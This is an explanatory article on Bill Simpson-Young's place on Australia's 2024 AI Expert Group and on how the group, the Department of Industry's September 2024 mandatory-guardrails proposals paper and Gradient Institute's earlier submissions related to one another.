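# Bill Simpson-Young on the Australian Government's Artificial Intelligence Expert Group

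## Why the group was formed and what it was asked to do (2023 to February 2024)

The Artificial Intelligence Expert Group (AI Expert Group) was a panel of twelve specialists that advised Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (the department) on possible mandatory rules for high-risk AI. Ed Husic, then Minister for Industry and Science, announced it on 14 February 2024 and listed its members in the department's *New artificial intelligence expert group* (2024). The members had already met once, on 2 February, and the group was due to run until 30 June 2024. Bill Simpson-Young, co-founder and chief executive of Gradient Institute, was one of the twelve.

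In Australian AI policy, guardrails are duties on those who build or use AI, such as testing a system before release, telling people they are dealing with AI, or keeping records. They are meant to prevent harm. High-risk AI is AI whose use could seriously harm people, groups or society, and the mandatory guardrails under discussion would apply only to it.

Simpson-Young began his career as a software engineer and research assistant in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. He worked on C4.5, software that learns decision rules from examples, which Gradient Institute's *Bill Simpson-Young* describes as one of the first machine-learning technologies in commercial use. He spent most of his later career leading research and development, first at the technology companies Canon and Unisys, and then at two publicly funded bodies, the computing research institute NICTA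 and the national science agency CSIRO. At Data61, CSIRO's data and digital arm, he was Director of Engineering and Design and led a team of 100 data scientists, engineers, designers and product managers. Their projects included data privacy, computational law and machine learning designed with ethics in mind. He also taught a master's course on IT innovation at the University of Sydney for seven years, and he holds degrees in computer science, history of art and cognitive science. Besides the federal group, he sat on the New South Wales Government's AI Review Committee and the Australian National University's Computing Advisory Board.

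Gradient Institute is an independent nonprofit founded, according to Husic's release, "to accelerate the ethical progress of AI-based systems". It holds public gatherings and publishes explainers on AI, including one on AI agents that began working together inside leading laboratories without being told to. It announced its chief executive's new role in *Bill Simpson-Young appointed to AI Expert Group*, which largely repeats the minister's list of members.

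### The 2023 consultation and the interim response

The group came out of a public consultation on "safe and responsible AI" that the government ran from 1 June to 4 August 2023. The consultation drew 510 submissions, 447 of them public, according to the Senate's *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024). The Department of Industry, Science and Resources says another 345 people attended virtual town halls and more than 200 attended roundtables. About a fifth of the submissions came from individuals.

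The Australian Government published its reply, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*, on 17 January 2024. Almost every submission had called for some government action, and respondents broadly agreed that voluntary promises from companies were not enough where a system could cause harm. Industry groups mostly wanted the government to amend or clarify existing laws, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new ones, perhaps a dedicated AI Act like the one then nearing approval in the European Union. Respondents also agreed that obligations should rise with risk, though some doubted that anyone could classify risks reliably, especially for models with no fixed purpose.

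The finding that mattered most for the group concerned timing. Australian law already covered a good deal of what AI systems do: privacy, consumer, anti-discrimination and online safety laws apply across the economy, and there are separate rules for medical devices, motor vehicles and financial services. But the government concluded that existing laws "likely do not adequately prevent AI-facilitated harms before they occur". (In the response's own summary of findings the word "likely" is missing.)

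The Department of Industry, Science and Resources explained the reasoning a few months later in *Online Safety Act Review* (2024), a submission to a separate inquiry. Many laws, including consumer law, mainly provide redress after harm has happened. This works badly when a system can harm many people before a regulator starts investigating. It also depends on people knowing they have something to complain about. A job applicant rejected by an automated system may not know that AI was involved, let alone be able to show that the system discriminated.

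Three immediate actions followed, which Husic set out in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible*. The National AI Centre, the government body that supports AI adoption, would work with industry on a Voluntary AI Safety Standard. The department would work with industry on voluntary labelling and watermarking of AI-generated material. An expert group would help develop options for mandatory guardrails. The interim response also listed "next steps" under four broader headings: preventing harm through testing, transparency and accountability; strengthening existing laws; international work; and maximising AI's benefits. The expert group came under the heading on preventing harm.

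The extent of the government's commitment to compulsory rules at this point is less clear than the coverage suggested. One passage of the interim response gives the immediate focus as "what mandatory safety safeguards are appropriate", while a later passage gives it as "whether mandatory safeguards are appropriate". A lawyer advising a company in January 2024 could have read the response either way, but King & Wood Mallesons' *Australian Government Interim Response on the regulation of AI* (2024), a law firm's briefing for clients, told companies that regulation was coming.

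### The remit

Copyright Agency's *Government announces temporary AI reference group* (2024) quotes the statement of purpose in the terms of reference, under which the group would advise the department on "immediate work to develop options for mandatory guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings. In its June submission, the department divided this work into three parts: defining high risk, developing a set of possible guardrails, and working out the legal means of imposing them.

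Defining high risk was probably the hardest of these, because the definition would determine who had to comply. The 2023 discussion paper had tied the idea to impacts that were "systemic, irreversible or perpetual", with surgical robots and self-driving cars as examples. The European Union's draft law instead listed particular uses, including recruitment, border control and parts of the justice system. Canada's bill left the definition to later regulations, but its companion documents used principles, such as how severely a system could affect a person's safety or rights. With a list, a business can quickly tell whether the rules apply to it. Principles make that less certain, but they can cover harmful uses that nobody thought to list.

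The department noted that other countries' attempts had raised questions about whether to ground the definition in people's safety, health and rights, how to avoid catching low-risk uses by accident, and how to stay compatible with definitions abroad. It also raised general-purpose AI, meaning models that people can use or adapt for many tasks. These fit poorly into any scheme based on uses. The department gave the example of a chatbot that poses little risk in customer service but could do serious damage in health care if it gave a wrong recommendation. If the risk arises only when someone uses the model, it is not obvious which duties the developer (the organisation that builds the system) should have beforehand and which should fall to the deployer (the organisation that puts it to use).

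On guardrails, the group's focus was testing, transparency and accountability, and the government had already given some indication of what each might involve:

- Testing could mean checks before and after release, some of them by independent experts, along with continuing audits and the reporting of security flaws.
- Transparency could mean labelling AI-generated content, telling people when they are dealing with an AI system, and publishing information about a model's limits and training data.
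- Accountability could mean naming the people responsible for AI safety inside an organisation and requiring training for developers and deployers.

By June the department's list of overseas examples also included impact assessments, human oversight in proportion to the risk, and a way for affected people to challenge an outcome.

The last piece of work concerned the legal form that regulation should take. Options ranged from clarifying and strengthening existing laws to measures for the whole economy, such as framework legislation or an Australian AI Act. Industry and academic respondents had disagreed about this, and their disagreement was still largely unresolved when the group took up the question. King & Wood Mallesons listed other matters that the interim response had left open, including whether there would be exceptions and whether Australia would ban any AI systems outright.

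The group advised officials in the department but made none of these decisions. The department said this advice came "ahead of the government's consideration and public consultation". Ministers would then choose what to propose, the public would comment, and any new law would need to pass Parliament. The department wrote of what guardrails could do "if adopted". The department, not the group, issued the proposals paper on mandatory guardrails in September 2024.

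Public accounts of the group, including Husic's release and the notice posted by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024), give no rules on pay, conflicts of interest, confidentiality or how often it should meet. Copyright Agency published excerpts from the terms of reference, but these cover only the group's purpose and the government's intention to establish a permanent expert body later. That intention went slightly further than the government's position in January, when it said in its interim response only that a permanent body "may be considered in future".

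### The twelve members

Husic presented the group as a mix of law, ethics and technology. The table follows the descriptions in the announcement.

| Member | Role | Field |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bronwyn Fox | Chief Scientist, CSIRO | Science leadership; Australia's representative on the panel for an international report on frontier AI |
| Aurélie Jacquet | Chair, national AI standards committee | Standards and certification |
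| Terri Janke | International authority in her field | Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property |
| Angus Lang SC | Legal practitioner | Intellectual property law and AI |
| Simon Lucey | Director, Australian Institute for Machine Learning | Computer vision, robotics |
| Jeannie Paterson | Founding co-director, Centre for AI and Digital Ethics | Legal and regulatory reform |
| Ed Santow | Co-founder, Human Technology Institute | Human-centred AI |
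| Bill Simpson-Young | Co-founder and chief executive, Gradient Institute | Safe and responsible use of AI |
| Nicolas Suzor | Researcher, QUT | Governance of digital technologies |
| Toby Walsh | Leading roles at Data61 and UNSW | AI research |
| Kimberlee Weatherall | Chief investigator, ADM+S research centre | Automated decision-making |
| Peta Wyeth | Researcher | Human–computer interaction |

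Eight of the twelve members were professors. Simpson-Young was the only one the minister introduced as a chief executive, and the only one there as the head of an independent nonprofit. Like Lucey, Walsh and Wyeth, he had a background in computing, but he had spent his career largely running teams that turned research into products. That experience was directly relevant to guardrails, which require people to carry out tests and keep records. The department later described the group as "spanning industry, academia, and legal expertise", but the announcement lists no member as working at a company that sells AI. Going by the announcement, Simpson-Young, who had spent years at Canon and Unisys, was among the closest the group had to an industry representative, though he no longer worked for a commercial firm.

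Simpson-Young also had ties to other members' academic circle. Nickels (2024), in *ADM+S researchers appointed to new Federal Government artificial intelligence expert group*, reported that four of the twelve members were connected to the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), a research centre that spans several universities. Suzor and Weatherall were chief investigators there, Paterson was an affiliate, and Simpson-Young's Gradient Institute was a collaborating organisation. The government had already drawn on ADM+S's submission to the 2023 consultation in its interim response, to explain how harms arise at each stage of an AI system's life. These connections are not surprising in a country with a fairly small pool of AI policy specialists, and nothing suggests they were improper, but they make the absence of any published rule on conflicts of interest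 more noticeable.

### Reception

Husic justified the group by its range of skills and the need for speed. He said he was confident that it would "get the balance right", and that it was imperative for the sophisticated models behind high-risk systems to be transparent and well tested. He also said the group was there to "steer the formation of mandatory guardrails", which treats the guardrails as settled, as the interim response had not. *Govt appoints AI expert group*, a news article reposted by Gradient Institute, reports that he argued on Sky News that the community expected action and the government needed to get moving. It also quotes Walsh, one of the members, as hoping that the government would respond well to the group's advice and invest more in AI. In UTS's *Ed Santow appointed to AI Expert Group*, Santow spoke of "positive reform".

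In the joint release *New Artificial Intelligence Expert Group a Missed Opportunity* (2024), the opposition Coalition's shadow ministers for communications and the digital economy, David Coleman and Paul Fletcher, welcomed the experts but questioned the group's "remit and longevity". Fletcher asked how anyone could expect serious policy advice from a body that would cease on 30 June. He wanted as much attention on competitiveness as on risk, and pointed out that Australia was producing fewer than 200 AI PhDs a year. Coleman complained of process without outcomes, as he had in January, when he called the interim response "a vanilla booklet which just kicks the can down the road". iTnews' *Gov considers mandatory guardrails for AI* reported that remark alongside a mostly warm reception from industry and academics. The Tech Council, for instance, thought that clarity about regulation would help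 business confidence.

Fletcher had a point about the dates, because the group had just under five months between its first meeting and its closing day. That is perhaps enough time to advise on a set of options, but not to follow them through consultation and into law. Many respondents to the government's own consultation had asked for a standing body with continuing expertise, so the worry was not only partisan. The charge of delay was also fair as a description, because eight months after the consultation opened, the government had not defined high risk, chosen any guardrails or picked a legal vehicle. But the Coalition's release contained no definition or list of duties either, and the department had not asked the group to consider the competitiveness measures Fletcher wanted or the investment Walsh hoped for.

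## What the September 2024 proposals paper contained and how far it was the group's work

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the proposals paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), on 5 September 2024. The paper covered all three of the group's tasks. It opened with a case for regulation, then proposed a definition of high-risk AI, listed ten guardrails and set out three ways of writing them into law. The public had until 4 October to comment. Michael Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland whose research on public attitudes the department had cited, thought this was too short. He argued in Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a collection of comments from the days around the release, that a one-month window put civil society at a disadvantage and favoured well-funded technology companies.

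### Defining high-risk AI

The department proposed two categories of high-risk AI. One covers systems whose uses are known or foreseeable, where the risk depends on the setting. An organisation would judge its own system against six principles, which ask it to consider:

- unjustified harm to a person's human rights, under Australian law or Australia's international obligations
- harm to a person's physical or mental health or safety
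- adverse legal effects on a person, defamation, or effects of similar significance
- harm to groups of people, or to the collective rights of cultural groups
- harm to the wider economy, society, environment or rule of law
- how severe and extensive any of these harms would be.

The last principle would probably decide most cases, because almost any system carries some risk of some harm on the list. The organisation would have to consider who could be affected, how many people that is, how likely the harm is, and how well its existing safeguards work. The department set no score or cut-off, but it gave borderline examples. Software that fills in payroll forms from attendance records is unlikely to be high-risk, but automated rostering could be, for instance if it did not account for employees' caring duties, making it harder for them to work. Facial recognition that unlocks someone's own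 phone is not necessarily high-risk, but a shop's use of facial recognition against theft might be, depending on what the shop does with the results.

The department leaned towards principles rather than a list of high-risk uses, mainly because a list can catch harmless uses and may not keep up with the technology. The paper summarises the areas that the European Union and Canada treat as high-risk, and the department still asked readers whether Australia should have a list. It also asked whether to ban some uses outright and whether to treat defence and national security separately, as the EU and the United States do.

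The Human Technology Institute (HTI) at the University of Technology Sydney answered these questions in detail. Ed Santow, who co-directs the institute and was a member of the expert group, wrote its submission with three others. In *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*, Farthing, Perry and colleagues (2024) preferred principles to a list and gave two examples of how a list can go wrong. If everything in health care counted as high-risk, so would a program that manages a hospital's stationery. A supermarket, however, could match shoppers' faces to their social media profiles and escape the rules, because supermarkets look like a low-risk setting. They suggested keeping the list as one factor among several, and weighing a system's public benefits as well as its harms. They also opposed a blanket exemption for defence and national security bodies.

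Their most practical suggestion was to let an organisation ask a regulator to review its own assessment of whether the law applied to its system. Under the department's principles, an organisation with a borderline system would decide this for itself. If it got this wrong, it would either skip important duties or spend money meeting duties that did not apply to it.

The department's other category is general-purpose AI, which it treated separately because a company that releases such a model cannot foresee everything people will do with it. By the time a harmful use becomes foreseeable, it may be too late to prevent the harm. The department therefore adapted a definition from Canada's bill that depends on what a model can do, regardless of its intended use.

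The paper does not make clear how many models this category would include. In one passage the department limits it to "advanced, highly-capable" models, but in another it says the government proposes to apply the guardrails to all general-purpose models. The second version would cover many more models, because the definition includes any model that people can adapt to a variety of purposes, however modest its abilities. Canada's bill covered all general-purpose models. The EU places a minimum set of duties on all of them and adds more for those that pose "systemic risk", meaning harm that could spread widely through the economy or society.

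The department asked whether Australia should set a similar threshold, perhaps based on computing power, and suggested 10^25 or 10^26 FLOPS. (The paper's glossary defines FLOPS as operations per second, a measure of computer speed, but thresholds of this size normally refer to the total number of operations used to train a model.) Noetel favoured the EU's approach because the companies building the most advanced models are usually the ones best able to manage the risks. HTI had no settled view and said it looked forward to working on the question with experts "like Gradient Institute".

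### The ten guardrails

The department divided the duties according to who has the information and control to deal with each risk. A developer usually knows what went into a model and can change it, while a deployer knows who is using the system and what for. The department drew heavily on the EU's AI Act and Canada's bill for the guardrails.

| Guardrail | Developer's duties | Deployer's duties |
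| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Accountability | Publish who is responsible, how the organisation will comply and what training staff receive | Publish who oversees and monitors the system in use |
| 2. Risk management | Identify and reduce risks before release | Follow the developer's instructions, manage the risks of the particular use and watch for new ones |
| 3. Data | Check and record the quality and origin of training and test data, and store it securely | Do the same for any data it adds |
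| 4. Testing and monitoring | Test the model against measures that suit its purpose, then refine it after release | Monitor the system in operation |
| 5. Human oversight | Build the system so that people can understand it and step in | Train the people who oversee it |
| 6. Informing people | Make it possible to label AI-generated content | Tell people when AI makes decisions about them or is talking to them, and label its content |
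| 7. Challenges | None specified | Set up a way for affected people to complain |
| 8. Sharing information | Explain the system's abilities, limits and risks to deployers | Report incidents and new risks to the developer |
| 9. Records | Document design, data, training and testing | Document deployment and use |
| 10. Conformity assessment | Check compliance with the guardrails before deployment | Reassess if retraining or other changes affect compliance |

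Where it would be impractical for a person to approve every output, the human oversight duty requires only that someone can review what the system did and reverse a decision. Organisations need only make their "best efforts" to label AI-generated content, because even the best watermarking methods have technical weaknesses.

Developers of general-purpose models would have heavier duties, including adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to bring out dangerous abilities. Anyone training a large state-of-the-art model with potentially dangerous abilities would also have to disclose the training run to the government.

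Vitomir Kovanović, an education researcher at the University of South Australia, told Scimex that the paper was a great start but gave little clarity about what developers and deployers would have to do. This seems fair. The guardrails set out the kinds of things an organisation must do, but mostly leave the standard it must reach to technical standards and later guidance. The department intended some of this flexibility because it wanted the guardrails to change with the technology and suit very different systems. It also recognised that record-keeping could be a major burden for small businesses, and asked whether they could keep less detailed records, as the EU allows.

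HTI called the list concise and reasonably practical, but wanted two additions. The first was a plan for safely retiring a high-risk system, including deleting personal data and warning people who depend on the service. The second was a duty to consult the people a system might affect. Farthing and colleagues thought consultation should be compulsory for government and that ministers should consider requiring it of business, although they accepted that it takes small firms a lot of time and money. The Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which the government released on the same day as the proposals paper, already included consultation.

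### An example: software that ranks job applicants

One of the department's examples is an automated CV-scanning service that determines whether someone is suitable for a job. The department classed it as high-risk because it could affect a person's access to work and discriminate against certain groups. To extend the example, suppose a software company builds a tool that scores job applicants, and a retailer uses the scores to decide whom to interview.

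Discrimination is the most obvious concern. The department cited a hiring program that Amazon abandoned because it favoured men. Missing out on a job can also count as an effect of "similar significance" to a legal one, and the department gave recruitment without human involvement as an example. An organisation must consider the principles together, so the tool's low direct risk to physical safety would not matter much. If hundreds of employers used the tool, one fault could shut the same people out of work across an industry, which makes the harm more extensive.

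The outcome is less clear if a recruiter reads every application and uses the scores only to set the reading order. The EU's law exempts some tools that only do preparatory work for a human assessment, but not tools that profile people, as a ranking tool probably does. The department said only that a similar exemption might suit Australia.

Assuming the tool is high-risk, most of the software company's work would come before the sale. It would have to:

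- find out where its training data came from and whether past hiring decisions had left a bias in it
- test how accurate the scores are for different groups of applicants
- design the tool so that a recruiter can understand a score and overrule it
- tell the retailer what the tool does badly
- complete a conformity assessment.

The retailer would name someone to oversee the tool and teach its recruiters what the scores mean. It would watch for signs of unfair results and report any problems to the software company. It would also have to tell applicants that AI is involved and give them a way to complain. This deals with part of the problem the department had raised in its June submission, that a rejected applicant may never learn that a machine played a role. HTI wanted to go further where a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect. It thought the organisations should be able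 to explain the decision and the deployer should tell people how to have a human review it.

The division of duties becomes less clear if the retailer retrains the tool on its own hiring records. The retailer would then be responsible for that data and would probably need a new conformity assessment. It might also become a developer, because the department's draft definition includes anyone who adapts a model. The department asked for advice on how much a deployer should be able to change before becoming a developer.

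It also left open whether the developer, an outside auditor or a public authority would carry out the conformity assessment. This is perhaps the most important gap in the scheme for a hiring tool. Farthing and colleagues pointed to a 2021 New York City law that requires independent bias audits of hiring software. According to the studies and reports they cite, companies sidestepped the requirements and failed to publish audits with poor results. They argued that self-assessment alone would not be enough, and suggested outside auditors for most high-risk systems and the relevant regulator for the riskiest. They noted that no Australian industry yet had much experience of auditing AI, so a strict rule might have been difficult to apply at first.

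### Three ways to make the guardrails law

The first option was to amend existing laws one sector at a time. Businesses and regulators already know these laws, so this would cause less disruption and, for a company working in a single sector, less duplication. But regulators could define terms differently, move at different speeds or decide that AI was not a priority. Existing laws also mostly bind the organisations that use AI, so in the hiring example, the retailer could end up with new duties while the software company had none.

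The second option was framework legislation, a single law that would give the whole economy one definition of high-risk AI and one set of guardrails. Its provisions would have no force until Parliament amended other laws to refer to them, and existing regulators would then enforce them. The guardrails could apply only as far as each existing law does, so they might not cover developers.

The third option was an Australian AI Act, with its own enforceable duties and an independent regulator, which could be a new body or an existing one with wider powers. The Act would apply the same rules across the economy and regulate developers directly. However, the government would need time and money to set up the regulator, and the Act could duplicate or complicate existing law. The department suggested carve-outs to address this overlap. Medical software, for example, could stay under existing medical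 device rules if these were already strict enough.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources did not name a preference, but its analysis seems to favour the AI Act. It warned that the sector-by-sector approach was likely to worsen existing gaps, but thought good drafting could deal with most of the Act's drawbacks.

HTI thought that either framework legislation or an AI Act could work, and preferred an Act closer to Canada's simpler bill than to the EU's law. It also proposed that a deployer that used AI to make a decision should by default be legally responsible for any unjustified harm, unless it could show that someone else, such as the developer, was at fault. In the hiring example, the retailer, not the rejected applicant, would have to settle with its supplier who was at fault.

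The institute had a reservation about the whole exercise because it believed that the main response to AI should be laws that apply to every technology, with AI-specific legislation in a secondary role. It declined to say whether the government had the balance between the two right.

Other responses were more straightforwardly supportive. The Law Council of Australia, the legal profession's national body, agreed with the emphasis on risk and prevention in *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024), and said that any framework had to be flexible enough to allow innovation. Chennupati Jagadish, president of the Australian Academy of Science, urged the government to introduce the guardrails quickly. None of these respondents opposed mandatory guardrails outright, but they were few, and mostly academics and lawyers, so their responses are little guide to what the companies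 that would have to comply thought.

### How much of the paper was the group's work

In the paper, the department acknowledged the group's advice alongside earlier consultations, continuing talks with industry, academics and civil society, and work across government. The only specific view it attributed to the group was that AI differs from other software in ways that "warrant a specific regulatory response". It did not say which principles, guardrails or legal options the group had suggested, or whether the members agreed on them. It credited the guardrails to a review of other countries' approaches and to "feedback from experts and stakeholders".

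Descriptions of the group's role from outside the paper vary. The government's news release, which Scimex reproduced, said that the group's work "informed" the paper. The ADM+S Centre's *Australian Government proposes ‘Mandatory Guardrails’ for High-Risk AI* (2024) says near the top of the page that the department developed the paper "assisted by" the group, but further down that the group "led the development of this proposal". The "assisted by" account is more likely to be right because it matches the government's wording and the group's advisory remit. Three ADM+S researchers were also in the group, so the centre had some reason to describe the group's role generously.

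The paper's content gives some inconclusive evidence of the group's influence. The department repeatedly refers to Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property, including in the guardrail on data, and this is Terri Janke's field. She may well have influenced those passages, though the department could also have taken the idea from earlier consultations. HTI's submission suggests the group had less influence. Santow had been advising the department for months, yet he put his name to the submission, which asked for two more guardrails, a reworked definition and tougher auditing. Either he had not persuaded the department on these points or he had developed them later. Either way, the paper does not necessarily represent every member's view.

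The group's own advice would show how far the paper was its work, but no separate report, minutes or written advice from it appears to be public. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists more than 100 releases in its freedom of information log for 2025 and more than 150 for 2026, and none of the subject lines names the group. This does not rule out a release in 2024, or one under a broader title. One 2026 entry, for instance, covers documents the minister held about the 2023 consultation.

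It is also uncertain whether the group continued after 30 June 2024, when it was due to finish. The permanent body meant to follow it was not ready. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) listed a ministerial briefing dated 25 June on the selection process for that body "with amended timeframe". The ADM+S Centre still described Kimberlee Weatherall as a member of the group in September, and HTI described Santow as one in October. But people often describe a recently ended role in the present tense, and there is no known announcement of an extension.

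Officials were still working on the paper after June, since it mentions a government policy released on 15 August. If the group finished on schedule, the department completed the paper without it.

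## What is known of Simpson-Young's and Gradient Institute's part

The main first-hand account is Gradient Institute's *Australian Government releases mandatory AI guardrails paper and voluntary AI safety standard* (2024), a short notice posted on 5 September, the day both documents came out. The institute said it had contributed expertise to both. According to the notice, the department developed the guardrails proposals paper "in consultation with" the expert group, of which Simpson-Young "is a member", and the Gradient team separately "had input" into the Voluntary AI Safety Standard.

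Husic appointed Simpson-Young, not the institute, to the group. Gradient's claim to have contributed to the proposals paper therefore rests on his being one of the group's twelve members. He may well have drawn on his colleagues' work, but the notice does not cover this. The voluntary standard was a National AI Centre project, and the institute's staff worked on it as outside contributors.

Gradient's phrase "in consultation with" is close to the government's statement that the group's work "informed" the paper, and weaker than the ADM+S Centre's claim that the group "led" it. Gradient was publicising its chief executive's role and had good reason to choose a stronger phrase, so its wording is some further evidence that the group only advised. Gradient also announced that it would make its own submission on the paper, as HTI later did, so it evidently did not regard Simpson-Young's advice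 as its final comment.

### The Voluntary AI Safety Standard

The National AI Centre began work on the standard around the time the expert group first met. According to the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, the centre called a meeting of leading AI specialists in February 2024 to develop the standard's scope, design principles and core content. In March, partners in the centre's Responsible AI Network, which brings together experts, regulators, training organisations and practitioners, hosted a series of roundtables. The centre then tested the main insights and some early content with a cross-section of interested parties.

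The February meeting was not a meeting of the expert group, which the committee describes separately. The centre was not yet part of the department, and the 2024–25 budget redirected $21.6 million to bring it in.

It is not clear what Gradient's team contributed. "Input" could mean anything from attending a roundtable to drafting part of the text, and neither Gradient nor the committee names the people at the February meeting. At a hearing in August 2024, independent senator David Pocock asked the department about the centre's consultation list, and the department replied in writing on 11 September.

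The finished voluntary standard has ten guardrails, nine of which closely follow the mandatory ones. In *Responsible use of AI*, a briefing from the law firm MinterEllison, Read, Evans and colleagues (2024) found one key difference in the tenth, under which organisations engage with their stakeholders instead of undergoing a conformity assessment. This makes sense because a voluntary standard creates no legal duty to certify. Following its steps on testing, transparency and record-keeping would still give an organisation much of the evidence it needed for a later assessment.

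The mandatory guardrails would apply only to high-risk and general-purpose AI, while any organisation could use the voluntary standard. The standard includes advice on buying AI, so that a business can write the guardrails into its contracts with suppliers. The retailer in the earlier hiring example could have used it to demand the test results for its applicant-scoring tool, without waiting for a law requiring the software company to provide them.

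Read and colleagues advised companies to adopt the standard to prepare for binding rules, which they thought might not take effect until 2025. They also noted that the standard matched ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and the risk management framework of the American standards agency NIST.

Gradient's work on the standard could also have affected the proposals paper indirectly, because the two lists are so alike. If the centre settled its guardrails first, the department may have borrowed from them. But the centre could equally have borrowed from the department, and both were working from the same foreign and international models.

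### The Senate hearing

While the expert group was still sitting, Simpson-Young gave evidence to the committee that the Senate had set up on 26 March 2024 to examine the opportunities and impacts of AI in Australia. Labor's Tony Sheldon was its chair and David Shoebridge of the Greens its deputy chair.

He appeared on 20 May, at the committee's first hearing, in Canberra. Parliament of Australia's *Additional Documents*, a list of written answers to the inquiry, gives that date for two questions that senators put to Gradient. Gradient Institute's own notice, *Bill Simpson-Young presents to Senate committee* (2024), is dated 10 May, but it describes the appearance in the past tense and refers readers to the transcript, so the institute must have written or updated it after the hearing. The appearance lasted 45 minutes and takes up pages 49 to 56 of the transcript. Gradient also made a written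 submission, number 100 of the 245 in Parliament of Australia's *Appendix 1*.

Both listed questions were "on notice", meaning the witness answers in writing after the hearing. Sheldon asked about the decline of Australian AI, and Shoebridge asked about risk assessment and evaluation. The committee received Gradient's answers on 17 June, about two weeks before the expert group was due to finish.

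Shoebridge's subject was close to the group's own work on testing, and other questions that day were on similar topics. Shoebridge also asked CSIRO about AI standards for the short to medium term. Senator Fatima Payman asked a policy centre at the Australian National University about the New York audit law that HTI later cited.

Other members of the group also had links to the committee. Santow made a submission under his own name, and CSIRO, where Bronwyn Fox was chief scientist, and the ADM+S Centre each made one too. Membership evidently did not stop people or their employers from taking part in a public inquiry on the same subject.

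The committee's November 2024 report cites neither Simpson-Young nor Gradient in its chapter on regulation. The chapter relies largely on Good Ancestors Policy, an advocacy group, when discussing the dangers of the most advanced models, and it quotes the technology company Infosys and the Kingston AI Group on auditing. It cites only the department's submission for its short description of the expert group, although a member of the group had appeared before the committee. Committees sometimes adopt an argument without citing the witness who made it, so Simpson-Young may have influenced the senators' thinking, but the chapter contains no evidence that he shaped their recommendations on regulation.

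The committee also collected mixed evidence on the state of the Australian industry, which Sheldon had asked about. The National AI Centre had counted 544 companies whose main business was AI in 2023, and AI's share of Australian job advertisements had grown more than sevenfold between 2014 and 2022. But the Pawsey Supercomputing Research Centre and Curtin University's data science institute told the committee that Australia was investing little compared with other countries.

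In discussing the cost of large AI models, the committee used CSIRO's written answers from the 20 May hearing. CSIRO estimated that adapting an existing large model to Australian data would cost about $100 million, and that training one from scratch on the scale of OpenAI's recent models would cost close to $1 billion. The committee's discussion of these costs does not mention Gradient.

### Gradient's positions and the proposals paper

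Gradient Institute was advising the government on AI regulation well before the group existed. Its *Response to Digital Technology Taskforce Issues Paper* (2022) went to a taskforce in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Its *Policy submission on the regulation of AI and automated decision making* summarises the institute's two main recommendations. The first was that regulation should set the terms on which systems built with AI may interact with the outside world and should not, in general, target AI technology itself. The second was that government should encourage companies, public bodies and nonprofits to take a mature approach to risk management.

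A year later, Gradient Institute criticised the government's 2023 discussion paper. The institute argued that the paper's risk-based approach, in which duties rise with risk, would manage risks badly because it did not aim controls at the particular risks of each application. For example, a hiring tool and a surgical robot might both count as high-risk, but a test for discrimination does not prevent surgical injuries. The institute also objected that the paper ignored new risks to public safety from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems.

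These were the institute's views, and only partly Simpson-Young's own work. Lachlan McCalman and Tiberio Caetano led the writing of the 2023 submission to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Simpson-Young was one of four contributing authors, as was Kimberlee Weatherall, who also joined the expert group. Two of the group's twelve members had therefore already put their names to the same criticisms, and if the group did press them on the department, either member could have been responsible.

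The proposals paper fits the 2022 recommendations fairly well. For most systems, the department's definition of high risk depends on how people use the system and whom it could harm, which is close to regulating how AI interacts with the outside world. The second guardrail requires a risk management process. The approach to general-purpose models fits less well, because defining them by what they can do is closer to regulating the technology itself. An Australian AI Act is perhaps closer to that too. But Gradient had qualified its recommendation with "in general", and by 2023 it was asking the government to deal with frontier models, so it had probably come to see them as an exception.

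Gradient had complained about badly aimed controls, and it got part of what it wanted. The duties on testing and risk management could be adapted to each system and its use. However, all ten guardrails would still apply to every high-risk system, and none would apply to a system just below the high-risk threshold.

The proposals paper matches Gradient's views most clearly on frontier models. Gradient thought the discussion paper had failed to acknowledge the dangers of these models. The proposals paper included duties on adversarial testing and the disclosure of large training runs to deal with those dangers. In September 2025, Gradient Institute told the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, that conventional regulation could work for some forms of AI but did not account for how unpredictable and poorly understood the most advanced systems are.

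This change is hard to credit to Simpson-Young's work on the expert group, because the government had taken note of the relevant concerns before the group first met. In November 2023 Australia joined 27 other signatories of the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In its interim response two months later, the government acknowledged that Australian regulation did not sufficiently address the risks of frontier models. According to the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, the government also listed weaknesses that respondents had found in the risk-based approach. These included that general categories capture specific risks poorly and that the approach could miss unpredictable risks from frontier models. Both points are very close to Gradient's criticisms. Gradient's submission may have helped bring them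 to the government's attention, but it was one of 510.

The other points of agreement also have several possible origins. The guardrails had European and Canadian models, and risk management was already central to the NIST framework. Many others also preferred laws that do not single out AI. Lorraine Finlay, the Human Rights Commissioner, told senators shortly before Simpson-Young's appearance on 20 May that existing laws should be adapted where possible, with specific rules for the gaps. HTI took much the same view in October.

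The Senate committee recommended that a new law explicitly list general-purpose models as high-risk, which would have put them under strict duties, much as Gradient might have wished. The committee justified this mainly by the conduct of the large technology companies, including their secrecy, market power and use of copyrighted and personal material, whereas Gradient's concern in 2023 had been public safety.

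There is no known record of dated advice from Simpson-Young that the department later adopted, or of an official or fellow member crediting him with a provision. Such evidence would strengthen the case for his influence. He may still have had an effect that left little trace, for instance by telling officials that a proposed test was impractical. Gradient offered auditing services to organisations that operate AI systems, so he could speak from some experience about what testing involves.

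The institute's auditing work also gave it a possible interest in the outcome, because compulsory assessments could have increased demand for its services. Nothing suggests that this affected Simpson-Young's advice, and many people with no such interest wanted stronger auditing. Still, members of an advisory group would normally declare this sort of connection.

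## What became of the guardrails and the permanent advisory body (October 2024 to December 2026)

The government never turned the ten guardrails into a bill, and in 2025 it dropped them, along with the permanent AI Advisory Body it had planned as the expert group's successor. Binding rules returned to the agenda in 2026, but in a narrower form.

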